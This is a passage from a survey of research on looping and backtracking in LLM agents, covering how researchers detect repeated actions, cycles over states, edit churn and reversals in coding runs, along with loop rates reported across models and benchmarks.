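A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers took 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had repeated a call and varied what the history contained. The agent chose the call in 73.7 percent of samples before it had ever made it, in 16.5 percent with the full record, and in 53.3 percent with the record of that call deleted. Deleting the record therefore reversed much of the drop. A note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it did not lower the initial rate (73.9 percent), so the agent was responding to the record of having made the call and not just to a mention of it.

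Forgetting probably has a smaller effect in ordinary runs than the first experiment suggests. The scaffold always kept the six most recent messages word for word, so real compression would not have removed the latest call. It also instructed the model to list completed actions in its summaries.

### Repeats that forgetting does not explain

When the scaffold compressed the history, 25.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the model's input. Another 32.1 percent repeated only calls that the scaffold had already summarized. The first figure is close to the 29.0 percent of runs that looped when the model had the full history. Compression therefore seems to add repeats due to forgetting, while the number with some other cause stays roughly constant.

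Agents may repeat actions partly because a model uses a record less as more text follows it. At the same 150 points, the agent repeated the call in 4.9 percent of samples if the history ended right after the call, compared with 16.5 percent later in the run. However, when the summaries explicitly listed every action tried, the loop rate was 62.7 percent, slightly worse than with ordinary summaries.

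In other cases the agent has the record but misunderstands the task. One CodeGym task asks for the number of clusters of online servers on a grid. Qwen3-8B searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The last two searches were consecutive, so the agent could still see the second when it made the third. The agent had left out an action that would have changed the result, as in the soap example in *AgentBench*.

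Dupty and colleagues see this as a general problem of agents repeatedly trying actions whose preconditions they haven't met. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with a penalty for every step whose observation had already appeared in the run. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 11.5 percent of the model's steps were repetitive by their broad rule, compared with 45.3 percent for a model trained with an earlier method. But the two models differed in more than the penalty. In a comparison where only the penalty differed, it reduced the share of steps with duplicate observations from 59.3 to 37.0 percent.

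Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without it, and it solved almost no additional tasks. The loop rate fell to 5.7 percent when only the calls that ran were counted, so counting only executed actions would hide most of the repetition. Blocking can also do harm where the environment changes. If the blocker were applied literally to the twelve-step run, it would answer the test command at step 4 with the result from before fix 1.

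Training worked much better. Whenever the agent repeated a call and later broke out of the loop, the researchers paired the repeated action y⁻ with the first later action y⁺ that was neither a repeat nor the same call. They then trained the model to favour y⁺ over y⁻ given the history x before the repeat, using a method called direct preference optimization. It minimizes

−log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

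where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its original behaviour. ("Preference" here means only which of two responses the training favours.) After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B's loop rate under compression fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent and its average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while its success rate barely moved, from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The larger Qwen3-32B went from 38.5 to 12.9 percent, and its success rate rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

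The smaller model's success rate did not change, which suggests that most of its repeats did nothing for the task. Some of the drop in repeats came from stopping sooner. At points where the original model had looped, the trained Qwen3-8B submitted a final answer 24.0 percent of the time, up from 3.6 percent. But repeats also became rarer at every stage of a run, so shorter runs do not explain the whole drop. Between steps 5 and 9, repeats fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent of steps.

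Some endless loops come from the agent's code rather than the model's decisions. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them that could make an agent run forever. In one, the program keeps prompting the model for a plan until it can parse the response. A trajectory from such a program could contain hundreds of near-identical steps caused by the retry loop.

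### Repetition and low-entropy choices

Another possible cause is that the model becomes too certain of its next action. Entropy measures this certainty. If the model assigns probability p(a) to each possible action a, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

It is zero when one action has all the probability, and highest when all actions are equally likely.

*TIDE* found much lower entropy on steps inside loops than on other steps, and concluded that most loops come from overconfidence. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that entropy starts to fall tens or even hundreds of turns before the repetition begins. They treat recent entropy significantly below that of runs without loops as an early warning. Both results count against one explanation for returning to an earlier state, that the agent is choosing more or less at random between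 options it finds equally good, because such an agent would have high entropy.

However, low entropy is not a reliable sign of a loop, because an agent that has just found the faulty line may have only one sensible next step. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replayed coding runs several times from each of ten points and recorded the next action. At five of those points, every replay produced the same action.

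The loop may instead cause the low entropy. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so each repeat makes the next one more likely. That can't explain an entropy drop that begins long before the first repeat, but a monotonous history might cause both the drop and the loop.

Experiments that change the entropy give mixed results. Duan and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, when a loop seemed likely. The loop rate fell from 13.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 26.7 to 22.9 percent for Klear-8B-SFT. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues compared runs at a temperature of 0 with runs at 0.7. At the higher temperature, Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 57.3 to 63.3 percent, and its success rate rose from 25.1 to 29.3 percent. The two studies define loops differently, which could explain some of the conflict. *DeLoop*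 counts a single repeat as a loop, and its higher-temperature runs were about two steps longer, which gave them more chances to include one. Duan and colleagues focused on agents that keep repeating themselves and rarely recover.

Findings about summaries also conflict. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, summarizing the history reduced looping, to 9.6 percent for Qwen3-Coder-30B. A summary removes the record of what the agent has done, but it also removes repetitive text that the model might otherwise continue. Losing the record may matter more in CodeGym runs of about fifteen steps, and losing the repetitive text may matter more in terminal sessions that last for hundreds of turns. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

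Another explanation is closer to a preference. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research by Pipis and colleagues that traced some looping in reasoning models to "risk aversion toward harder correct actions". Such a model repeats an easy action because it avoids the difficult one that would make progress. If that is a preference, it is stable, since the model makes the same choice every time.

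## How are cycles over environment states detected?

Detecting a return to an earlier state requires comparing states, whereas Chen and colleagues compared actions and observations. Researchers usually compare states using hashes. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do.

The basic procedure has five steps.

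1. Choose what counts as the state, such as the text of every file in the project.
2. Normalise it by removing differences that don't matter, such as the time of day.
3. Compute the hash.
4. Look up the hash in a table that stores the last step at which each hash occurred. If it is there, the steps since then form a cycle.
5. Store the current step as the latest visit to that state.

If the state is the text of the file, the twelve-step run has three state returns. The agent returns the file to version A when it removes fix 1 at step 5 and again when it removes fix 2 at step 8, and to version B when it reapplies fix 1 at step 10. Each time, the table already holds the file's hash. The hash also recurs when the agent only reads the file or runs the tests, but those steps are not returns because the agent has not left the state.

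### What should the state include?

The first two steps of the procedure involve most of the judgement. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls one description of states finer than another if any two states that match under the first also match under the second. The finest description keeps every state distinct, and the coarsest treats them all as one. Here are four descriptions of the twelve-step run.

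| What the state includes | Steps counted as returns |
|---|---|
| Whether the file differs from version A | 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| The text of the file | 5, 8, 10 |
| The text of the file and the latest observation | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| The text of the file and a log that grows with every test run | none |

The coarsest of these descriptions produces a false return at step 6 because it treats fix 1 and fix 2 as the same, so the first attempt at fix 2 looks like a return to fix 1. Using the log hides all three real returns because the log is longer each time the agent comes back. But a finer description doesn't always lower the count. Adding the latest observation removes the return at step 5 but creates new ones at steps 9 and 11, because the description can now change and change back while the file's text stays the same.

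Programs that scan websites for security holes have long had trouble recognizing when two pages are the same state. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Web Application Security Testing* (2020) found that strict hashing methods reported hundreds of states on Facebook and on the cinema site Fandango, over 95 percent of them duplicate content. One naive method treated a user's list of GitHub projects as a different page if the number of projects changed. The paper's remedy was a hash that tends to give similar pages the same value, but any tolerance for small differences can also merge states that differ in something important. *TIDE* matches text exactly in text environments. For screenshots, it uses an image model to turn each one into a vector, and it treats two screenshots as the same state if the similarity of their vectors is above 0.999. A single ticked box might not change the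 vector enough for the screenshots to count as different states.

Partial observability makes cycles harder to detect because the researcher may have only what the agent saw. A settings screen can look the same before and after the agent saves a file in another program, so hashing screenshots would falsely indicate a return to an earlier state. Scrolling changes the screen but not the underlying state, so it can hide a real return.

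Even a perfect record of the environment leaves out what the agent knows. In *MNIST-PRO*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) hid images of handwritten digits and let models view them through a small movable window. The image never changes, so any move back to an earlier window position is a state return. In some conditions, the scaffold discarded earlier views and left the model with only its written notes, so going back could be the only way to check a stroke that the notes described badly. A low number of returns was not clearly a good sign either, because models often guessed with much of their move budget unused.

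*Learning to Explore* (2026) points out that a complete state would include the agent's memory, but then there would be too many distinct states to compare. Ngo raised the same difficulty with the traveller who comes home with memories of the trip. As a compromise, the paper labels each environment state with its "visitation depth", the number of times the agent has revisited it. Its training method then compares actions only with others taken in the same state at the same depth. This is sensible because the right action in a state can change between visits. In the twelve-step run, a reasonable next edit to version A is fix 1 on the first visit, fix 2 on the second, and perhaps fix 1 again on the third.

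Another option is to ignore returns where the agent learned something. *IntentNav* (2026), which studies agents that search indoor spaces for objects, defines a Redundant Revisit Ratio. A step counts only if it adds nothing to the explored area and brings the agent within 0.3 metres of a place it has already visited. But the paper also measures how often an agent moves more than a metre away and comes back within 15 steps, and treats a high value as a sign of active exploration. A short look down a corridor could raise both measures, since walking back usually reveals nothing new. For coding, the equivalent would be to count a return only if the agent had learned nothing since its last visit. None of the returns in the twelve-step run would then count, because the agent tested an untried fix before each one.

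### Detectors in running agents

Some scaffolds check for recurring states during the run. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), a scaffold for operating desktop software, forces a change of strategy when the same screen recurs three times without progress. Its formula counts matches only among the current screen and the two before it, so the rule is triggered when three screens in a row look alike. An agent alternating between two screens would not trigger it, although a separate model that reviews the recent trajectory might detect the loop.

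Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, built a detector for Android phones that also looks for short cycles between a few screens. Each detection adds a warning to the deciding model's input. If a second detection follows before the agent reaches a new screen, the scaffold marks the current subgoal as failed and makes a new plan. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the deciding model, the detector fired 43 times across 22 of 232 runs. It had little opportunity to help, since it fired in fewer than one in ten runs. Success was 79.4 percent with the detector and 80.0 percent without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

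### The Loop Ratio

*TIDE*, which dates from February 2026, uses a stricter test than a single return. It defines a cycle as a stretch of the trajectory that begins and ends in the same state, sᵢ = sⱼ, with no smaller cycle inside it. An action that changes nothing is a one-step cycle. A cycle becomes a loop only if the agent has just completed an identical one, with the same states and the same actions. The Loop Ratio is the share of actions spent in loops:

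LR = Σ (j − i) / total actions

where the sum is over all loops, each running from step i to step j. The reasoning behind the rule is that an agent may use a cycle to find a new path, whereas repeating it straight away suggests that the agent has not adapted.

Omohundro's traveller scores high on this measure. If the traveller makes four circuits of three taxi rides each, the first circuit does not count and the other three do, giving a ratio of 9/12, or 0.75. (This counts each ride once. Circuits that start at different cities overlap, and adding them all up, as the formula literally allows, would give a ratio above 1.)

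The twelve-step run has a Loop Ratio of 0 because no cycle repeats consecutively. The agent goes from A to B and back, then from A to C and back. If the state is the text of the file, the three returns don't even count as cycles under *TIDE*'s definition, which doesn't allow one cycle to contain another. Each stretch between visits contains a test run that left the file unchanged, which is itself a one-step cycle.

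Because of this exclusion, a coding agent could apply fix 1, run the tests, remove the fix, and repeat this a hundred times, and its Loop Ratio would stay at 0 because every round includes a test run. Adding the latest observation to the state would solve this. A count of state returns would detect the repetition immediately, but it would also count the sensible removal of a failed fix in the twelve-step run. Neither measure would detect an agent that wrote a hundred different bad fixes without ever returning to an earlier state.

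Another problem is that *TIDE*'s published pseudocode, as written, counts only one-step loops, because each step of a longer repeated circuit completes its own cycle and overwrites the record of the previous one. The code that produced the results may differ. If it doesn't, the figures below mostly describe agents that kept repeating an action with no effect, such as walking into a wall.

The five environments are BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes), Sudoku, ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). None involves editing code. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models in the study, had Loop Ratios of at most 0.2 percent in every environment. The table gives the ratios, in percent, for three model families, with the smaller model first in each.

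| Models compared | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct → Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 15.8 → 1.0 | 32.0 → 37.7 | 22.5 → 4.2 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 36.7 → 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2 → 0.0 | 5.4 → 9.5 | 14.7 → 2.7 | 0.9 → 0.0 | 2.1 → 1.6 |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-32B | 7.6 → 1.2 | 16.7 → 5.1 | 9.5 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.1 |

In most of *TIDE*'s comparisons, larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. *TIDE* concludes that this holds consistently, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen and Llama models looped more. Despite its size, gpt-oss-120b also spent 9.5 percent of its actions in loops in ALFWorld and 9.2 percent in WebShop.

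To relate loops to progress, *TIDE* measures how early an agent solves its tasks. Let Pₜ be the share of tasks solved within t steps, and let t_max be the step limit. The Area Under Variation is

AUV = (1/t_max) Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁)/2

with the sum running from t = 0 to t_max − 1. In FrozenLake, tasks with many loops had low AUV, but so did some tasks with few. *TIDE* therefore describes a low Loop Ratio as necessary but not sufficient for efficient progress. The necessary part is close to arithmetic, since steps spent going in circles delay any solution. The other part is easy to see by comparing models. Llama-3.1-8B spent only 5.4 percent of its FrozenLake actions in loops and solved 12 percent of the tasks, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct spent 37.7 percent in loops and solved 61 percent.

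The Loop Ratio is also closer to a measure of rigidity than of instability. Suppose an agent always takes the same action π(s) in state s, and the environment is deterministic. If the agent ever returns to a state, it will repeat the same circuit until it runs out of steps, even though its ranking of the options in each state never changes. The low entropy that *TIDE* found on loop steps is consistent with this. The traveller with circular preferences would behave the same way, so the ratio can't distinguish circular preferences from a fixed rule applied without memory. An agent whose ranking changed just once would probably score close to 0.

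### Recovery in LLM-WikiRace

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes et al., 2026) measures what happens after a model returns to a page it has already visited. The model must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. Each prompt gives the current page, the target, up to 50 links and a list of the pages visited so far. Each page is a state, so detecting a return requires no decision about what to normalise. The study reports three measures.

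- Loop frequency is the share of games in which the model visits any page more than once.
- Recovery rate is the share of those games that the model goes on to win.
- Average maximum visitation is the number of visits to the most-visited page, averaged over games.

On games of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73 percent of games, so loop frequency alone does not distinguish them. But Kimi K2 recovered in 29 percent of its looping games and Llama in 17 percent, which is roughly 32 and 19 recoveries over 150 games each.

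Recovery from loops depends heavily on difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13 percent of easy games and won 62 percent of those. On hard games, whose shortest solutions take 7 or 8 links, nearly all models looped in more than 80 percent of games. The best recovery rates were 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Elsewhere the paper gives 1 percent for Opus 4.5, which can't be right because the model won 18 percent of hard games and only 8 percent of its hard games had no loop. GPT-5 Nano's average maximum visitation on hard games was 7.1.

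Across models, the success rate fell by about one percentage point for each additional point of loop frequency. As with repeated actions, run length explains part of this, because a game ends as soon as it is won, while a lost game lasts all 30 steps.

Ziomek and colleagues also read 18 trajectories each from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the runs with loops, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had already visited the page, but it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, a village in Haryana, India. From step 8 it mostly went back and forth between Bawal, the subdistrict that contains the village, and Rewari, the district that contains Bawal. Its reasoning on Rewari's page was that a subdistrict's page would list its villages, but when it found no link to Rojhuwas on Bawal's page, it reasoned that the district's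 page might have one.

The goal never changed, and each move was reasonable for someone arriving at that page for the first time, even though the loop looks like thrashing. The model could see which pages it had visited, so a missing list of pages can't explain the loop. But the prompt did not include its earlier reasoning, so it may have had no information about why it had left Rewari. In another game, Gemini 3 chose Athens from the Parthenon page at steps 9 and 15, for much the same reasons. At step 26 it identified the loop, chose Ephesus instead, and won.

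### Finding cycles without a state

Many applications have no convenient state to hash. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in the logs of a multi-agent stock-market assistant. The researchers collected 1,575 trajectories and labelled 57 as containing a bad cycle, meaning that the agent hit its recursion limit or kept producing information it already had. They did not count repeated calls that made progress as bad cycles.

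Their best method has two stages. It first looks for sequences of function calls whose frequency in a trajectory is more than half a standard deviation above the average. If it finds one, it converts the outputs of related calls to vectors and flags the trajectory if any two have a similarity above 0.83. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that contain a bad cycle, recall is the share of bad cycles that the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

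| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of caller and called function | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Frequent sequences of calls | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Frequent sequences, then similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The combined method found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. Its accuracy was 98 percent, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 96 percent. George and colleagues also report each method's results at the thresholds that worked best on these same trajectories, so performance on a new application would probably be worse.

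Many false alarms from the similarity test came from share prices. Two companies' price histories contain different information, but as text they are similar long lists of numbers, so an agent comparing the companies appeared to be fetching the same data twice. This is the same problem as a coarse state description, but with outputs.

### Revisiting in written reasoning

Models can also repeat themselves in their reasoning, before they act. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) made models write their attempts at puzzles in a fixed format that a program could check. They call a return to an explored state or partial solution a "state revisitation", and an endless repetition of the same few steps an "infinite self-loop".

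Their examples, from QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use a game in which the player must make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. In one trace, the model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found a solution. It also tried 12 + 13 + 2 − 8, the same sum in a different order. A detector would miss that repeat unless it sorted the terms before hashing. In another trace, the model alternated between two candidate solutions about 90 times and used up its token budget.

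Lu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that models revisit states because they have no explicit list of what they have tried and notice repetition mainly in recent text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) studied a simpler case by training small models on random walks through a graph, where circling and making progress can be distinguished exactly. The models were large enough to represent the correct solution but did not learn it in training. On that account, some loops result from gaps in what a model has learned and are weak evidence of what it prefers.

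Lu and colleagues' definition allows for revisits that are not faults. They count a state as necessary if every way of deleting it, alone or with other steps, would make the path impossible or lose a solution or dead end that the search had found. A search that backs out of a dead end to try another branch can therefore be fully systematic. The proof that optimal plans have no loops would remove this detour, because it assumes the agent already knows where the dead ends are.

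Some evidence links cycles to better reasoning. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) drew graphs of models' reasoning and found about five cycles per sample in a large reasoning model, while its base model followed mostly straight paths. It concludes that cycles improve performance, but training also changed other things about the model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cycles. Each node in these graphs is a cluster of similar internal states, so returning to one may mean only that the model is doing a similar kind of thinking again.

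Agents can also return too rarely. *TraceML* (2026), a study of agents that develop machine-learning models, counted a return when a version was more like some earlier version than the one just before it, with something different in between. Agents almost never returned, which the study treats as a weakness. They did recover from setbacks (OpenAI's Codex regained its best score after 89 percent of them), but they could do so with local edits to their current approach. By this measure, the agent in the twelve-step run did something unusual when it went back to fix 1 after fix 2 failed.

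## How are edit churn and reversals counted in code?

For a coding agent, most of the state is text, so researchers can compare versions line by line as well as check whether the agent returned to an earlier one. The comparison shows how much the agent wrote, how much of that it later removed, and which edits only partly undid earlier ones.

### Churn, reversal and overwriting

Let Sₜ be the contents of the project's files after step t, and let aₜ and dₜ be the numbers of lines that step t added and deleted. Edit churn is the total over the run:

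G = Σ (aₜ + dₜ)

A modified line counts twice, as one deletion and one addition. Let N be the number of lines added and deleted in a direct comparison of the original files with the final ones. The share of the changed lines that leave no trace is then

L = 1 − N/G

Lines can drop out of the final result in three ways.

- An exact reversal returns the files to an earlier version. The step changes something (Sₜ ≠ Sₜ₋₁), but the result matches a version from before (Sₜ = Sᵢ for some i < t).
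- A partial reversal cancels only some of the agent's earlier changes, for example by deleting six of the ten lines that fix 1 added.
- Overwriting replaces lines that the agent wrote earlier with new text, for example by rewriting those six lines.

When the state is the text of the files, an exact reversal is the same as a state return, so comparing hashes is enough to find it. Partial reversals and overwriting produce new versions, so finding them requires a record of which step wrote each line.

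Here are the five edits of the twelve-step run.

| Step | Lines added | Lines deleted | Churn so far | Difference from the original | Earlier version restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | A |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 32 | 12 | none |
| 8 | 0 | 12 | 44 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 54 | 10 | B |

The five edits change 54 lines in total, and the final difference is 10 lines, so L = 1 − 10/54 ≈ 0.81. The other 44 changed lines do not appear in the final difference. Three of the edits restore an earlier version.

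A third figure comes from counting reversals line by line. Let Rₜ be the number of lines that step t deletes after the agent had added them, plus the number it restores after the agent had deleted them. The reversal share is Σ Rₜ / G, which here is (10 + 12 + 10)/54, or 59 percent. It is lower than 81 percent because L also includes the lines of both fixes when the agent first wrote them. The reversal share also counts partial reversals, but blank lines and closing brackets need some care because they can match a deleted line by accident.

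All of these numbers depend on the length of the rejected fix. If fix 2 had been 100 lines long, L would have been 96 percent for the same sequence of decisions. An agent that considered both fixes in its written reasoning but typed only fix 1 would have scored zero, because churn measures only changes of mind that show up as file edits.

The churn count also depends on the counting method. Some agents change one line of a 300-line file by writing out the whole file again. Counting the text in the tool call would record hundreds of changed lines, whereas comparing the file before and after would record two, one deleted and one added.

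### Replaying the edits

The final patch shows only the difference between the first and last versions, so any sequence of edits between those two versions produces the same patch. The patch from the twelve-step run adds ten lines, the same ten an agent would have submitted if it had applied fix 1 right after reading the file and then stopped.

Replaying an agent's edits recovers the sequence of changes that led to the final code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026) replays the edits and also records, after each one, which step last wrote each line and which step deleted each missing original line. Programmers call such a record blame, after the Git command that shows who last changed each line.

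Replay reproduced the submitted patch in 96.7 percent of runs, ranging from 89 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna to 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If a shell command wrote a file, the method reconstructs the version after that command by undoing the later structured edits, but this often fails on harder tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks in five languages, a third of the patches contained at least one block that the method could not trace to a step.

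The study used blame to find which steps wrote the unneeded code in final patches, and did not count reversals. Counting them would require keeping the blame record from every step and replaying every file the agent touched. In the twelve-step run, the final record credits all ten surviving lines to step 10 and doesn't show that the agent had written the same lines at step 3. The study also replays only the files that appear in the final patch, so it would miss a file that the agent edited by mistake and then completely restored.

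A replay can reproduce the final patch but get the intermediate versions wrong. If one shell command changes a file and another changes it back, a replay that misses both will still end at the correct patch.

Even so, the study's results suggest that agents often undo their own edits for ordinary reasons. In 4,860 of the 6,728 runs analysed, all of the agent's own tests passed at some point, and in 62 percent of those the agent kept editing. For 2,939 of these runs, the study reports how the later edits affected a patch that already resolved the task. The edits changed the source code in only 208 runs and cancelled out in 1,259 (43 percent), leaving the patch as it had been. Briefly removing a fix to check a new test would have this effect.

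Debugging leaves a similar pattern. Agents often add print statements to find a bug, but only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks of code in the final patches came from steps that explored or reproduced a problem. The agents had evidently removed nearly all of their temporary code. Each removal adds to churn, even though a reviewer would be annoyed if the agent left the code in.

### Distance from a correct patch

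Churn treats all edits alike, whether they bring the code closer to a solution or not. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured direction instead. They turn each patch into a set of features, where a feature is a file name, a plus or minus sign, and the text of a changed line. Let d(t) be the features of the agent's changes at time t, and let P be the features of a patch known to pass the tests. The distance is

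D(t) = 1 − max |d(t) ∩ P| / |P|

where the maximum is over all the known correct patches. D is 1 when the agent has reproduced no line of any correct patch, and 0 when it has reproduced all of one. Extra lines do not raise the distance, because the researchers did not want to penalise harmless additions such as comments.

The correct patches come mainly from other runs. The researchers had 105 attempts at each task, five by each of 21 models. On SWE-bench Verified, 474 of the 500 tasks had at least one successful run, with an average of about 82 per task. For the other 26 tasks, they used the developers' fix.

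An edit counts as backtracking if it increases D. The backtracking rate is

(edits that increase D) / (edits that change D)

A related measure of the setback at time t is B(t) = D(t) − M(t), where D(t) is the current distance and M(t) is the lowest distance the run has reached so far. B(t) returns to zero when the agent gets back to that lowest distance.

Suppose the twelve-step run resolved the task and version B is the only known correct patch. D falls from 1 to 0 when the agent applies fix 1 at step 3, and rises back to 1 when it removes the fix at step 5. Adding and removing fix 2 does not change D, assuming the two fixes share no lines. D falls to 0 again at step 10. One of the three edits that changed D increased it, so the backtracking rate is 33 percent, whereas three of the five edits are exact reversals.

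The table shows backtracking rates for some of the models, in percent, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved. SWE-bench Pro is a similar benchmark with larger tasks. The backtracking rates cover only successful runs.

| Model | Backtracking, Verified | Backtracking, Pro | Tasks solved, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9 | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2 | 1.7 | 80.8 |
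| Claude Sonnet 5.0 | 9.9 | not reported | 84.0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 9.0 | not reported | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 6.5 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.8 | 1.1 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 0.9 | 0.3 | 76.8 |

How often a model backtracks is only weakly related to how many tasks it solves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all solved about 80 percent of tasks, but their backtracking rates were 14.2, 9.4 and 1.3 percent, respectively. The share of runs with at least one backtracking edit varied even more, from 2 percent for GPT-5.2-codex to 36 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

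A model's rate varies with the tasks, so the table doesn't rank the models by how changeable they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate drops from 14.2 to 1.7 percent on the larger tasks, and Opus 4.6's drops from 9.4 to 0.4 percent. Patch size probably explains much of the drop. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually wrote the whole patch in one edit. If an agent applies such a patch, removes it once and puts it back, a third of the edits that matter are backtracking. A patch spread over several files takes many edits, so undoing one of them barely affects the rate.

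Gupta and colleagues describe a Gemini 3.1 Pro run in which backtracking was useful. The agent's first edit to the astropy library was already a correct fix. It then restored the original file to compare the behaviour with and without the fix, and in doing so found a second, unrelated bug. It fixed that bug and reapplied its first change. D went from 1 to 0, back to 1, then to 0.5 and 0. (In other runs, backtracking destroys a correct patch for good, which is a more serious matter.)

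The choice of command can also determine whether such an experiment counts. Git's stash command sets changes aside so that the programmer can test the original code and then restore the changes. Gupta and colleagues exclude these stash-and-restore pairs from the measure because the interruption is temporary. The Gemini agent did much the same thing with a different command, and its edit counted as backtracking.

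As a check, the researchers also counted explicit undo commands as a share of edits. The ranking was nearly the same, with 14.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.7 percent for Opus 4.6 and almost none for the GPT models. This supports the replay results, although the count misses edits that an agent reverses by retyping the old text.

### Measuring against the agent's own choice

The distance measure has a weakness in that it always includes a successful run's own final patch in the set of correct patches. Gupta and colleagues first tried scoring each run only against patches from other runs, but some successful runs then ended at a distance above zero only because no other run had produced the same text. Adding the run's own patch guarantees that every successful run ends at D = 0.

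It also means an edit can count as backtracking because of what the agent decided afterwards. Suppose that in the twelve-step run, fix 2 had instead passed all the tests at step 7 and the agent had submitted version C. If no other run used fix 1, version C would be the only relevant correct patch. Adding and removing fix 1 would then leave D at 1, and the run would have no backtracking. Yet in both cases, the agent removes fix 1 at step 5 for the same reason and with the same information.

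For unusual solutions, the measure mostly detects whether an agent came back to something it had abandoned. An agent could try five unrelated fixes, keep the last one and score zero, while another could test two fixes properly, return to the first and score 33 percent. The measure also doesn't show whether the version the agent settled on was better than the one it gave up, since the final patch is at distance zero by construction. This is a problem for a study of preferences, because the agent's last choice becomes the standard for judging its earlier ones.

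### Churn after merging

"Churn" has another meaning in software research, where it usually refers to changes to code after developers have merged it into a shared repository. The best-known figures come from GitClear, a developer analytics company, which examined about 153 million changed lines and counted a line as churned if someone reverted or updated it within two weeks (Harding, 2024). GitClear projected that churn would double between 2021 and 2024, and linked the rise to AI coding assistants.

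GitClear's categories cover reversals, but only those that reach the repository. A line that a developer adds, removes and adds again counts as updated and churned, not as newly added. But if the agent in the twelve-step run commits only its final patch, GitClear counts ten new lines and no churn.

Later GitClear figures are harder to interpret as a warning about AI. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* lists a January 2026 study in which heavy AI users produced 9 times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. The proportion of their code that churned may have been about the same. GitClear also cautions that the productivity gap partly reflects who uses AI the most. GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* compares 2,172 developer-weeks with and without measurable AI use, so it measures the output of people, not individual lines by agents.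 The trade publication LeadDev reports on a larger analysis by GitClear and the software company GitKraken of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Only a quarter of all commits in that analysis were AI-assisted, so it is risky to attribute an overall trend to them.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, first posted in January 2026) instead tracked individual lines of code. It followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) had added to 215 open-source repositories. It separated Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise more closely. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, so the results describe agents that are now more than a year old.

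The main statistic is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines in the same repository are to change at any given moment. A value below 1 means agent lines last longer.

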